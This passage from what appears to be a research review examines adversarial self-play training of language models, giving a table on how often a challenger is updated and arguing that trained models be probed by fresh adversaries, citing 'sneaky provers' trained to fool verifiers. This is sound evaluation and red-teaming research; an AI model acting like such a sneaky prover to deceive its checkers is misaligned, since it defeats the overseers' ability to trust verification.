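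Random challenges should go through the same process as adversarial ones. eva's uniform-selection control did this by changing only how prompts were chosen, but UniGame and MATE had no such control.

Chen and colleagues ran the most informative test of a frozen challenger, with three training runs for each setting. They varied how often the challenger learned:

| Challenger updated | Multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces programming |
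|---|---|---|---|
| No training of either role | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Never | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Every 10 steps | 95.1% | 54.6% | 32.4% |
| Every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| Every step | 93.7% | 55.6% | 37.5% |

A challenger that was never updated produced about 90% of the gain from updating every five steps on multiplication, three quarters on equations, and a third on programming. On programming, updating the challenger added about 5 points, or six problems out of 123. Updating every ten steps did worse than never updating on two of the three tasks, so the benefit depends on the update interval, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. They also reported the best test accuracy reached during each run, which tends to inflate every figure.

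In a separate test, the challenger wrote 6,400 arithmetic problems before training began. These problems were less varied, and the learner did worse. But the challenger wrote them 16 at a time under different instructions, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the learner.

A new adversary should search for weaknesses in the finished model. The opponent from training is a poor substitute. Classifiers trained against FGSM, for example, resisted it but failed completely against PGD. Self-RedTeam's equilibrium theorem can't replace this test either, because nobody has shown that training reaches the equilibrium. For a system that writes problems, researchers could freeze the trained learner, start a fresh challenger from the original model, and measure how many steps it needs to find valid problems that the learner fails. Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar test on their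 verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them.
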